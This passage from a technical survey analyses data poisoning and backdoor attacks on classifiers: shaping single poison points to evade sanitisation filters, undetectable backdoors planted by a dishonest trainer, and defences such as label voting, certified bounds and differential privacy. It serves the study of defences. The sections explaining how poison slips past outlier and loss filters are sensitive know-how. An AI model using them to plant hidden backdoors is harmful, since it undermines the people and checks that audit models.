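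Adding copies of the point also lowers the leverage of each one. With two copies, each has a leverage of about 0.5. With twenty, this falls to about 0.05, which is right at the cut-off for a data set the size of Spambase.

Koh and colleagues' attacks exploit the same weakness in other filters. A detector that removes points far from their nearest neighbours will keep a poisoned point that has several others close by, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. The researchers raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data by concentrating the poisoned points in a few places chosen to satisfy the filters. They concluded that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, and that a robust defence must allow for an attacker who coordinates many points.

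An attacker who adds only one poisoned point has no others to coordinate it with. Deleting that point removes the attack's entire effect, so the comparison between the models trained with and without it is as clear as it can be.

A defender who doesn't know which example is poisoned will include it when computing the spread of the data. The poison inflates that spread in its own direction, which makes it look less extreme. On Spambase, this would reduce its apparent distance from 500 standard deviations to about 48. But with n honest examples, a single far-out point can't reduce its apparent distance below about √n standard deviations, however far out it is. At 48 standard deviations, the poison would still look more than six times as far away as a typical honest email.

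Robust covariance estimates remove most of this distortion. Peter Rousseeuw's minimum covariance determinant searches for the most compact subset containing at least half the examples and measures the spread from that subset alone. This helps most against groups of outliers, which can inflate the spread so much that they no longer stand out. The ordinary estimate is good enough against a single poisoned point when the data set has many more examples than features.

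### What certified sanitisation guarantees

Tests against known attacks can't show that a filter will stop new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to cover all attacks. Their defender removes every example outside a "feasible set" and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Their certificate is an approximate upper limit on the model's average loss on clean test data, whatever poison the attacker adds, up to a chosen fraction ε of the number of honest examples.

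The derivation runs from the loss on test data to a quantity that a computer can minimise:

1. With enough data and regularisation, the average loss on clean test data is close to the average loss on the honest training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the honest examples is no greater than the total loss on the honest and poisoned examples together.
3. If the filter removes few important honest examples, the defender can ignore the effect of those removals.
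4. For any fixed weights, the most damaging poison consists of copies of the feasible point with the highest loss. The average loss on the honest data plus ε times that highest loss is therefore an upper limit, and the defender can look for the weights that make it smallest.

The certificate depends on the first and third steps, which are approximations. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst feasible point for the current weights and adjusting the weights in response. The points it finds form a candidate attack, which shows how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve.

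Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters, one based on a point's distance from its class average and the other on its distance along the line between the two class averages. They first gave the defender the true averages, which a real defender wouldn't know. With 30% poison, they certified errors of at most 7% on images of handwritten ones and sevens and 10% on images of dogs and fish, and no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. When the defender had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, the handwritten digits were still safe with 5% poison or less, but 30% poison raised their error to 40%, because the attacker could shift the averages and therefore the filters.

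This certificate looks very strong when there is only one poisoned point. The digit data has 13,007 training examples, so ε is 1/13,007. Even a feasible point with a hinge loss of 100 would add less than 0.008 to the limit on the average loss.

But a limit on average loss gives no protection against a backdoor, because the average covers only inputs without the patch. When the poison lies in an unused direction, the poisoned model meets every limit on clean loss that the clean model meets, yet the patch still flips its predictions. Steinhardt and colleagues stated explicitly that they studied attacks on overall accuracy, not attacks on particular inputs.

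Their two filters don't prevent such a backdoor either. The filter along the line between the class averages doesn't limit how far a point can lie at right angles to that line. The filter on distance from the class average applies the same limit in every direction, so a poison in an unused direction passes if it is short enough. With C = 1, a length of 1 is already enough for the strongest imprint.

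Steinhardt and colleagues suggested that later filters might use the covariance of the clean data, which would amount to limiting whitened distance. Such a filter does restrict backdoors in ridge regression. Suppose a defender with 2,300 honest emails and a reliable covariance estimate rejects every training example more than 15 standard deviations out, about twice the typical distance on Spambase. Any remaining poison then has a leverage below 0.09. Under the same assumptions as before about the poison's label and the clean output, a patch would have to be at least 168 standard deviations long for the poison to add 1 to the output.

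## The view that a shaped point can pass data filters

A filter compares each training example with the rest of the data by a fixed measure. The opposing view is that an attacker who knows the measure can choose a point that looks ordinary by it but still changes the model. Koh and colleagues, who made the best-documented case for this view, concluded that "simple data sanitization defenses fail" and doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. They argued that, for many kinds of data, an attacker can skew a data set's statistics even if the defender knows exactly what honest examples look like.

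Their evidence comes from attacks with dozens or hundreds of poison points. Some of it applies to a single point and some doesn't.

### Five filters against coordinated poison

Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the hinge loss. Before training, the defender scored every example and discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The researchers tested five such filters separately and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the test error under every filter. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

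In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, and μ_y is the average of the example's own class.

| Filter | Score | How many poison points pass it together |
|---|---|---|
| Class centre | Length of x − μ_y | Each stays within the limit |
| Slab | Size of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | Each stays within the limit |
| Training loss | Hinge loss under a model trained on all the data | The model learns to fit them |
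| SVD | Length of the part of x outside the main subspace | As a group, they pull the subspace towards themselves |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | They lie close to one another |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions containing most of the data. The defender kept just enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared length.

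With 3% poison, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews, under whichever filter worked best for the defender. The poisoned texts had to have whole-number word counts but didn't have to form sentences, so a person reading them might have noticed something wrong. The researchers had in mind data sets too large for anyone to read.

### What carries over to one point

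A single poisoned point can also have low training loss, because the defender computes the loss under a model that has already trained on the poison. On Enron, an attack that ignored the loss filter reached an error of only 10% against it, while a version that kept the loss of its poison points low reached 24%. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. Dropping the examples with the highest loss during training removed many clean images but not the poisoned images that made the attack work.

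A single point in an unused direction can score even better on the filter. Under the hinge loss, its loss is exactly zero once its length reaches 1/√C, which is the best possible score.

An attacker with a single poisoned point cannot use clustering to get it past a filter, because all its neighbours are clean. Koh and colleagues proved that, for this kind of classifier, an attacker can place all the poison at two locations, one for each class, without weakening the attack. The attacker still needs as many copies as before, about 124 emails for 3% of Enron, so the result does not show that two training examples are enough.

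Koh and colleagues report that the attack in these experiments would have been just as effective without the filters based on SVD and nearest neighbours. These filters failed because the poison points were clustered, and of the five filters they are the two most likely to catch a lone poison point. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about the one-point attack.

The findings on regularisation don't transfer either. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation could make their attacks more damaging, because it left the model less able to fit both the poison and the honest data. But for a single poison in an unused direction, the ridge imprint always shrinks as regularisation gets stronger (as C falls). Koh and colleagues' Enron models averaged the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which corresponds to a C of about 0.0027. At that setting, one poison point could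 leave a hinge imprint of at most 0.05, and would need a length of about 19 to reach that maximum.

Shaping a point to pass a particular filter also requires knowing roughly where the filter's limits are, which depends on the data. The attacker in Peinemann and colleagues' theorem about random directions never sees the honest data, so we can't assume that the same attacker could shape a point to pass the filter.

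### Two poison points with the same imprint

Leverage is the share of a prediction that an example's own label decides. It is not a reliable warning sign for a single poisoned point, because a point with low leverage can affect the model as much as one with high leverage.

In an unused direction, the ridge imprint of a poison with label 1 is C·r/(1 + C·r²). Replacing r with 1/(C·r) gives

(1/r) / (1 + 1/(C·r²)) = C·r / (1 + C·r²)

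which is the same number. Every long poison therefore has a short counterpart that leaves an identical imprint, and the same patch works for both. With C = 1, the counterpart of a poison of length 3 has length 1/3:

| | r = 3 | r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge imprint | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ridge leverage | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Residual in the ridge model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hinge imprint | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hinge loss after training | 0 | 0.89 |
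| Unregularised leverage | 1 | 1 |

For a poison with a label of 1, the imprint is √(C·h·(1 − h)), where h is the ridge leverage. The imprint is largest at a leverage of 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides, so a long poison and a short one with the same imprint have leverages that add up to 1. The long poison strongly affects its own prediction, but the model soon fits it, after which the poison stops changing the weights. The short one affects its own prediction weakly but keeps changing the weights until the end of training.

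A defender who looks only for high ridge leverage can miss the short poison. Its loss stays high because the model never fits it, but whether a loss filter would remove it depends on how well the model fits the honest data. The clean Spambase models misclassified about 17% of test emails, and every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. If the error rate is similar on the training emails, a filter that discards the 5% of each class with the highest loss would discard only honest emails and keep a poison with a loss of 0.89. On data that the model classifies almost perfectly, the same poison's loss would stand out.

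The last row of the table shows a simple remedy, which is to leave the 1/C term out of the leverage calculation. A lone poison in an unused direction then has a leverage of 1, whether it is long or short. Measuring whitened distance exactly would expose both long and short poisons for the same reason.

The remedy is weaker if honest data vary a little along the direction. Along the direction of least variance in Spambase, the squared honest values sum to about 0.92. In a ridge model with C = 1, the counterpart of the published poison of length 10 would have length (0.92 + 1)/10, or about 0.19. Its ridge leverage would be 0.02, below 0.025, the upper bound on the average leverage of honest emails. It would lie about 10 standard deviations from the centre, compared with a typical distance of 7.5, so a filter with a limit of 15 would keep it.

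This calculation assumes that the clean model outputs zero for the poison. It also uses a ridge model, whereas Peinemann and colleagues trained their Spambase classifiers with the hinge loss. The attacker would still need a conspicuous patch, because adding 1 to the output would take a patch of length about 10, or some 500 standard deviations in that direction.

### When there are as many dimensions as examples

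Leverage distinguishes a poisoned point only if honest examples have much lower leverage. Honest examples can have equally high leverage when the data has more features than examples.

The average can be worked out from the data table X, which now includes every training example. The ridge leverages are the diagonal entries of the matrix X(XᵀX + I/C)⁻¹Xᵀ. A short calculation of their sum gives

average leverage = (1/n)·Σ λ_j / (λ_j + 1/C)

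where n is the number of examples in the table, and each λ_j is the sum of the squared values of the data along one principal direction. At most n or d of these sums are above zero, whichever is smaller. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and without regularisation every term with λ_j above zero equals 1. So if d is at least n and no example is a combination of the others, every example has an unregularised leverage of exactly 1.

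Ridge regularisation lowers these values but doesn't restore the contrast between poison and honest data. For examples of length 3 and C = 1, the average leverage can be as high as this:

| d/n | Highest average leverage, unregularised | Highest average leverage, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0.9 |

A poison of length 3 in an unused direction has a ridge leverage of 0.9, which is 36 times the average in the first row and equal to the average in the last row. Its counterpart of length 1/3 has a leverage of 0.1, which is well below the average in the last row.

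The data reach the maximum in the last row when all the examples are at right angles to one another, as random vectors in very many dimensions nearly are. The nearest-neighbour filter then fails too, because any two examples of length 3 are 4.2 apart and the poison is also 4.2 from each of them. The SVD filter fails because the data spread evenly over as many directions as there are examples, so there is no main subspace for the poison to lie outside. Whitening can't help, because a new honest example also points in a previously unseen direction.

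Real data are more repetitive than this, and honest examples usually have near neighbours. But high ratios of d to n are common, and Koh and colleagues had three data sets with a ratio above 1:

| Data set | n | d | d/n | Error, clean | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 0.06 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.1 | 1.3% | 8% |
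| Enron emails | 4,137 | 5,116 | 1.2 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3.6 | 11.9% | 29% |

The one data set with far more examples than features resisted the attack. Four data sets are too few to establish the cause, especially as they differ in other ways. Koh and colleagues suggested that both the number of dimensions and the overlap between the classes matter, but left the question open. They also found that stronger regularisation did not weaken their attacks, which is evidence that the attacks did not depend on overfitting. The pattern in the table therefore fits the argument about leverage, but may have another explanation.

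Peinemann and colleagues end their paper with a related conjecture that the set of all reasonable-looking texts or videos has so many dimensions that an attacker could pick a random direction within it without triggering an ordinary outlier detector. They left this for future work and did not test it. Their data sets were tables of measurements and small images.

The conjecture holds only if a random direction can look reasonable and the dimensions outnumber or nearly outnumber the examples. Adding a random vector to a video's pixels produces static, so the attacker would need a way to choose at random among plausible videos and still get a vector nearly at right angles to the honest ones. Text has many dimensions, but a defender with billions of documents may still have a low d/n. The conjecture is most plausible for a small classifier trained on a few thousand long documents.

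The patch must also look like plausible data. Peinemann and colleagues' patch for Spambase was no longer than the longest clean email, but their patch for the CIFAR-10 image dataset was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

### One image against a frozen network

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* how much one ordinary-looking example can affect a model when the features outnumber the training examples. They attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish. They froze InceptionV3, a large image network, so that it only turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, then trained a final layer on those numbers using 900 pictures of each class and one poisoned picture.

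This was targeted poisoning, so unlike in a backdoor attack, the attacker did not alter the target picture at test time. A person would correctly label the poisoned picture as a dog, but the frozen network produced nearly the same 2,048 numbers for it as for the target picture of a fish. Once the final layer had learned to classify the poisoned picture as a dog, it also classified the target as a dog.

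The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and at most 0.4. An earlier method had succeeded in 57% of attempts on the same task.

Shafahi and colleagues attributed the attack's perfect success rate to the ratio of features to examples. The final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every label exactly, including the poison's. Every picture would then have an unregularised leverage of 1, so leverage could not have singled out the poison. The attack also needed the earlier layers to be frozen. When all the layers of a smaller network were trained, the earlier layers adapted and moved a lone poison back among the pictures of its own class.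 The attack then needed about 50 poisoned pictures, and still succeeded at most 60% of the time.

This poison is hard to find by distance because its features lie among those of ordinary fish, but its label differs from theirs. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this mismatch to build a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. The filter finds each training example's k nearest neighbours in the network's features and drops the example if its label is not the most common one among them. The nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues tested uses only distance, not the neighbours' labels.

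Against 16 sets of 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the vote removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and every attack failed. A filter based on distance to the class centre caught 395. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that they can't form a majority. For one poisoned image, a k of 3 is enough. They did not test the filter on the one-image attack, but a single poisoned image surrounded by clean fish images should be the easiest case.

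Later attackers found situations in which the vote is less reliable. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which studies a stronger attack of the same type, confirms that the filter catches all the poison once k is about twice the number of poisoned examples. But the filter usually failed when the poisoned examples outnumbered the honest examples of the target's class, and it was less effective when the target belonged to none of the classes in the training set. A single poisoned example can't outnumber a class, but it can aim at a target outside the training classes, where there may be no group of honest neighbours to outvote it.

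By 2022 the vote was no longer enough against attacks on networks trained from scratch. When Yang and colleagues tested it against 500 poisoned images designed to imitate the gradient that a wrongly labelled target would produce, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%. They did better by repeatedly dropping examples whose gradients were unlike those of the rest of their class. With a frozen network, this cut the success rate of Shafahi and colleagues' type of attack from 40% to zero without reducing accuracy.

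Here the attacker could poison 500 of 50,000 training images, yet succeeded 40% of the time, less often than Shafahi and colleagues had with one image among 1,801. The two experiments also used different networks and different limits on how far the attacker could alter an image, so the ratio of features to examples may explain only part of the difference.

The label vote protects less against a backdoor than against an attack on a single prediction. To change the prediction for one fish, the attacker has to place a point labelled "dog" among the fish, whose labels disagree with it, but a backdoor poison doesn't need to be near any particular example. If a poison of length r lies in an unused direction, its squared distance to an honest example x is |x|² + r², so its nearest neighbours are the shortest honest examples, whatever their class. In a spam filter, these might be the emails with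 the fewest words. If most of those are legitimate and the poison is labelled "not spam", it passes the vote.

### The experiment that would settle the dispute

Testing Koh and colleagues' filters against single poison points like those of Peinemann and colleagues would settle most of the disagreement, provided that the test compared points equally useful to the attacker, since a filter that catches strong poison and misses harmless poison is working as intended.

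The researchers would therefore set the backdoor's required success rate in advance. They might require a patch of a set length to flip the predictions for 95% of test inputs. Without a limit on the patch, an attacker could pair an ordinary-looking poison with an enormous patch. They would also need to test the same patch on clean models for comparison.

They would then vary d/n while changing as little else as possible. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images, so random subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images would cover ratios from about 3 down to 0.06. At each ratio, they would run the five filters, leverage, whitened distance and the label vote against two attackers, one who chooses a random direction and one who knows the data and the filter. They would record how many honest examples the defender has to discard to remove the poisoned point. A defender might accept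 losing one image in a thousand, but probably not one in three.

If a visible outlier is unavoidable, at least one filter should rank the poison near the top whenever d/n is small, even against the informed attacker. If a shaped point can pass the filters, the informed attacker's poison should rank among the ordinary examples even at a ratio of 0.06. The arithmetic of leverage suggests that the poison is easy to find at low ratios but becomes hard to tell from ordinary examples somewhere before d/n reaches 1. The experiment would show where that happens and whether most real data sets lie above or below that point.

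## The view that inspecting a finished model cannot rule out a backdoor

Data filters need the training data, but many people who use a model never see that data and can only inspect the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a certain kind of linear classifier without inspection revealing it. Nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof rests on an assumption from cryptography that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

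Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records. But the company could keep a secret method for slightly altering any application so that the classifier approves it, and sell the alterations to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares the attacker's training procedure with an honest one. An inspector receives a model from one of the two and must decide which one produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible secret.

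Black-box undetectability applies to an inspector who can only query the model. White-box undetectability is stronger because the inspector receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for an inspector who sees only average losses. A poison point in an unused direction achieves this weaker version because the poisoned and clean models have exactly the same loss on clean data.

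Their black-box result applies to any model. The attacker adds a check that only the holder of a secret cryptographic key can satisfy. Without the key, no efficient search will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, although someone who reads the model's code may notice the check.

A plain linear model cannot contain such a check, because it consists only of its weights. A customer can also copy a linear regressor with d queries, one per feature, because setting one feature to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the output equal to that feature's weight. The white-box result is therefore the relevant one here.

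### Linear classifiers on random features

A plain linear classifier can only separate two classes with a flat boundary. Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, are a cheap way around this. The training software draws many random vectors g and random shifts b, and computes a new feature from each pair:

cos(2π(g·x + b))

It then trains an ordinary linear classifier on these cosines. The random vectors stay fixed, and training sets only the linear weights.

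The attacker in the white-box theorem is the company that trains the model, and it tampers only with the random draw of the vectors g. It uses the client's data unchanged and trains the linear weights honestly. Afterwards it can flip the prediction for an input by adding a secret vector to it, as long as the original output was not too close to zero. The same vector works for every such input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the vector.

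The theorem holds whatever method the company uses to train the linear weights, including methods designed to resist evasion. The patch is also much shorter than the changes that would normally flip a classifier's predictions. Those changes typically have a length of about √d, while the patch's length can grow as slowly as any small power of d.

### Why the weights and the training data do not help

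The proof relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors, in which the task is to tell which of two kinds of random point cloud you have, in hundreds of dimensions. In one kind, the points follow a bell curve in every direction, while in the other they do so in every direction but one, along which they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers.

Anyone who knows the secret direction can project the points onto it and see the layers. The points look like a bell curve when projected onto almost any other direction. There are far too many directions to try them all, and principal component analysis doesn't help because the points are spread almost equally in every direction.

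In 2021 Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient way to tell the clouds apart would let a quantum computer efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers are confident enough that these problems are hard to base new encryption on them.

The attacker draws the vectors g from a layered cloud, and an honest trainer draws them from an ordinary one. If an inspector could tell the resulting models apart, anyone with a cloud of unknown type could find out its type by using its points as the vectors g, training a classifier on them, and showing the classifier to the inspector. But telling the two types of cloud apart is assumed to be infeasible.

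This argument also explains why extra information does not help the inspector. The linear weights come from an honest calculation on the random vectors and the data, so anyone who has both can compute them. The data have not been tampered with and do not depend on the secret direction.

### Looking for the backdoor with ordinary statistics

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with standard Python libraries and then tried to detect it. Their main experiment used data with 64 features and a model with 1,200 cosines. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. The secret patch flipped 87% of predictions, and at least 99.8% after the researchers changed one setting. A random patch flipped 49%, so a change of this size was enough to scramble the predictions, but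 only the secret patch reliably reversed them.

They ran six tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence that the difference is real.

| What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries of the random vectors, compared with a bell curve (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | p = 0.39 |
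| The same question, with the Shapiro–Wilk test | p = 0.18 |
| Directions in which the random vectors spread unusually widely | None found |
| Distribution of the model's outputs | p = 0.08 |
| How often the model predicts each class | p = 0.74 |
| Shape of the distribution of confidence margins | p = 0.31 |

The researchers repeated two of the comparisons, one on the random vectors and one on the model's behaviour, in ten settings with 64 to 128 features and 600 to 2,400 cosines. The secret patch altered 8% to 50% of the features. The lowest p-value was 0.076, and the differences did not grow as that share increased.

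These results are much weaker evidence than the proof, because the experiment covers six tests while the proof covers every efficient test. The first test compares single entries with a bell curve, but the layers appear only in a particular combination of entries.

Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no significant differences. They present this as a check that the tests were sensitive enough, but comparing clean models shows only how often the tests raise false alarms. To measure sensitivity, they would have had to plant a cruder backdoor and see whether the tests caught it.

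The proof doesn't guarantee that backdoors in these particular models are undetectable either. It describes what happens as the number of dimensions grows, and the researchers chose the models' sizes for convenience. They compare this with factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers. They also did not test an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

### A dishonest trainer and a dishonest contributor

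The attacker in the white-box theorem has a different kind of power from someone who contributes one training example:

| | Dishonest trainer | Contributor of one poison point |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The random vectors behind the features | One training example |
| Training data | Honest | Include the poison |
| Calculation of the linear weights | Honest | Honest |
| Effect of retraining on the same data | Removes the backdoor, if the random vectors are fresh | Reproduces the backdoor |
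| What a defender with the data must search | All possible secret directions | n training examples |

The theorem doesn't extend to the second column. Ridge regression has no random draw for an attacker to tamper with, because its objective has a single minimum and every honest run that converges ends there. There are also few enough candidate points that a defender with the data can check them all by deleting one at a time, as Cook's distance does. A poison point may still be hard to pick out if honest examples look just as unusual, but more computing time would not help with that.

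Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest, without proving it, that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. They cite defences that look for unusual directions in a network's features.

When developers train a linear classifier on features from someone else's frozen network, the supplier of those features is in the same position as the dishonest trainer, even if the developers have clean data and train the classifier honestly. Checking the data and the linear layer is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor. The proof covers random cosine features, and a similar result holds for a simple network with random weights, so these results do not show that every downloaded network could hide a backdoor this well.

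Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can build a neural network whose backdoor survives any amount of further training by gradient descent. Without regularisation, an imprint in an unused direction is just as persistent, because the gradients of clean examples never change the weight there. With the L2 term used here and a learning rate of 0.1, the imprint shrinks by a tenth at each step and is less than half its original size after seven steps.

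To stop a dishonest trainer, the client could supply the random numbers, demand proof that the trainer drew them honestly, or have several independent servers generate them together. None of these remedies stops a poison point, because its contributor never touches the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose adding random noise to each input many times and averaging the model's outputs. They prove that this protects against patches much shorter than the noise, under certain smoothness conditions. But in a linear regressor, noise that averages to zero cancels out and leaves the original output, including the effect of the imprint. Averaging a linear classifier's predictions over bell-curve noise makes its score change more gradually, but the score still crosses zero at the same place, so the patch flips the same inputs as before.

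### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) tried to get around undetectability by removing backdoors without looking for them. They compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

One of their methods is for tasks in which the true labels are close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input, the defender does not query the model at that input. Instead, the defender:

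1. picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input;
2. queries the model at both points;
3. extends the straight line through the two outputs to predict the output at the suspicious input;
4. repeats this with new points and takes the median of the predictions.

The method chooses the points it queries so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs will therefore rarely affect the queries, and taking the median discards the occasional bad result. The number of queries does not depend on the number of dimensions, and the basic version needs no labelled examples.

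This works well against a model that is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few, but it does nothing to a linear backdoor. A linear model's outputs along any straight line of inputs also form a straight line, so extending that line gives exactly the output the model would have given.

In the toy spam filter, the email with both made-up words had an output of −0.13. The procedure returns −0.13 for every pair of points, so the median is −0.13 too and the spam still gets through.

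This does not contradict the theorem, which requires that inputs be spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes, and that the model already be very accurate on most of them. To guarantee an error of at most δ on the suspicious input, the basic version of the theorem requires errors of at most δ/(20d) on nearly all ordinary inputs.

If the made-up words never occur in ordinary emails, the patched email lies outside the region and the guarantee does not apply. If ordinary emails do contain them, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the imprint lowers the filter's output by 0.33 on average. The filter then fails the accuracy condition, which the defender can test with a sample of correctly labelled emails. So for a linear model, the procedure adds no protection beyond the accuracy test.

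A refined version uses fresh labelled examples to estimate the model's systematic error and subtract it. This could correct a linear error, but only if the fresh examples vary along the direction that the poison used. A defender with enough trusted examples could also train a new linear model. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that removing a backdoor is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than retraining from scratch, and retraining a linear model usually takes few.

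### Recognising a patched input

A defender may not need to know whether the model has a backdoor, as long as they can tell when someone is using it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
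3. The attacker replaces the classifier with another of the same type that gives a different answer on the trigger but changes at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can examine the classifier fully and see its outputs on random inputs. The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered classifiers could swap roles and no defence would work.

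Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the type of classifier, and not otherwise. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers like those used here, it is d, the number of features. For the defender to win almost every time, the backdoor would therefore have to change the classification of far fewer than one email in 57 for Spambase, and far fewer than one review in 89,527 for the IMDB reviews.

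The bound comes from how the defence works. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs using the suspect classifier, then uses that sample to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this with many samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the classifier's label.

Each sample must be large enough to predict well but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. With 57 features, a sample of about 570 inputs keeps the average prediction error below 10%. If the attacker changed one input in 5,700, such a sample has at most a 10% chance of containing a changed input. When the fraction of changed inputs, ε, is close to 1/d, where d is the number of features, no sample size meets both requirements.

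Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of classifier that computers can learn efficiently, including linear classifiers. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general.

The one-point attack doesn't fit the rules of this game, because a patched input is not a random draw from the ordinary inputs. But the idea behind the defence can still work. Suppose a defender has the toy filter's outputs for the three honest emails and finds the shortest weight vector that reproduces them. This copy has the clean filter's weights for the honest words and a weight of zero for the made-up ones. On the patched email, the copy gives 0.54 and the poisoned filter gives −0.13, so the defender can detect the patch by comparing the two outputs.

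This check requires clean inputs but not their true labels. It also flags legitimate emails that contain the made-up words. If the clean inputs vary even slightly along the poison's direction and the defender has enough exact outputs, the copy also reproduces the imprint and the check fails.

Repeated use could also give the attacker away. Collins and colleagues point out that their backdoor adds the same vector to every input, which might show up in a log of inputs even if the model looks clean. The one-point attack has the same weakness when the attacker reuses a patch. If a spammer adds "florbit" and "quenzle" to every message, those two words will keep appearing together in otherwise unrelated emails.

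## The view that training should limit what any one point can do

The checks described so far look for an unusual training example, a backdoor in the weights, or a patch on an incoming email. A defender who controls training can instead limit how much any single example, poisoned or not, can change the model. This defense works best against a one-point attack, because its guarantees weaken with each poison point the attacker adds.

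Two methods guarantee a limit on what any one training point can do. Differential privacy adds random noise to training to mask the effect of any one example. Partition voting trains many models on separate pieces of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

### Differential privacy as a limit on the attacker

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a published model from giving away the data of any one person. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and for any set S of possible models,

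P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the random noise in training. A small ε means one example can hardly change the odds of any outcome. The δ term allows for rare exceptions and is often 0.00001 or less.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a limit on poisoning. Let S be the set of models on which the attack succeeds. Let p be the probability of success when the attacker uses the patch but has planted no poison, and let q be the probability with the poison in the training set. The definition gives

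q ≤ e^ε · p + δ

It applies equally to the models on which the attack fails. Swapping the roles of the two training sets gives 1 − p ≤ e^ε · (1 − q) + δ, and rearranging this gives

q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p − δ)

Both limits hold, so the defender can use whichever is lower. Ignoring δ, they work out as follows:

| ε | Highest success rate if the patch alone works 5% of the time | Highest success rate if the patch alone works 50% of the time |
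|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 70% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 82% |
| 2 | 37% | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

At ε = 1, a poison point can raise a 5% success rate to at most 13.6% plus δ. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

The limits rise quickly with the number of poison points, because k points multiply ε by k in the formulas. At ε = 1, two points could raise the success rate from 5% to 37%, and three could raise it to 95%. To protect against larger groups, the defender needs a smaller ε. At ε = 0.1, an attacker would need at least 24 points to get from 5% to 50%.

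The values of p and q must describe the same attacker. An attacker who has copied the model's weights through queries can use evasion instead of poisoning, so p is already close to 1. In that case, limiting q with differential privacy doesn't help, because it limits only what the poison adds.

### What the noise does to an unused direction

Without noise, a clean ridge model has zero weight in any direction the training data doesn't use, so a patch in that direction has no effect until the attacker plants a poison point. Differential privacy removes this protection because its noise makes the weight nonzero, which lets a patch change the model's output even without a poison point.

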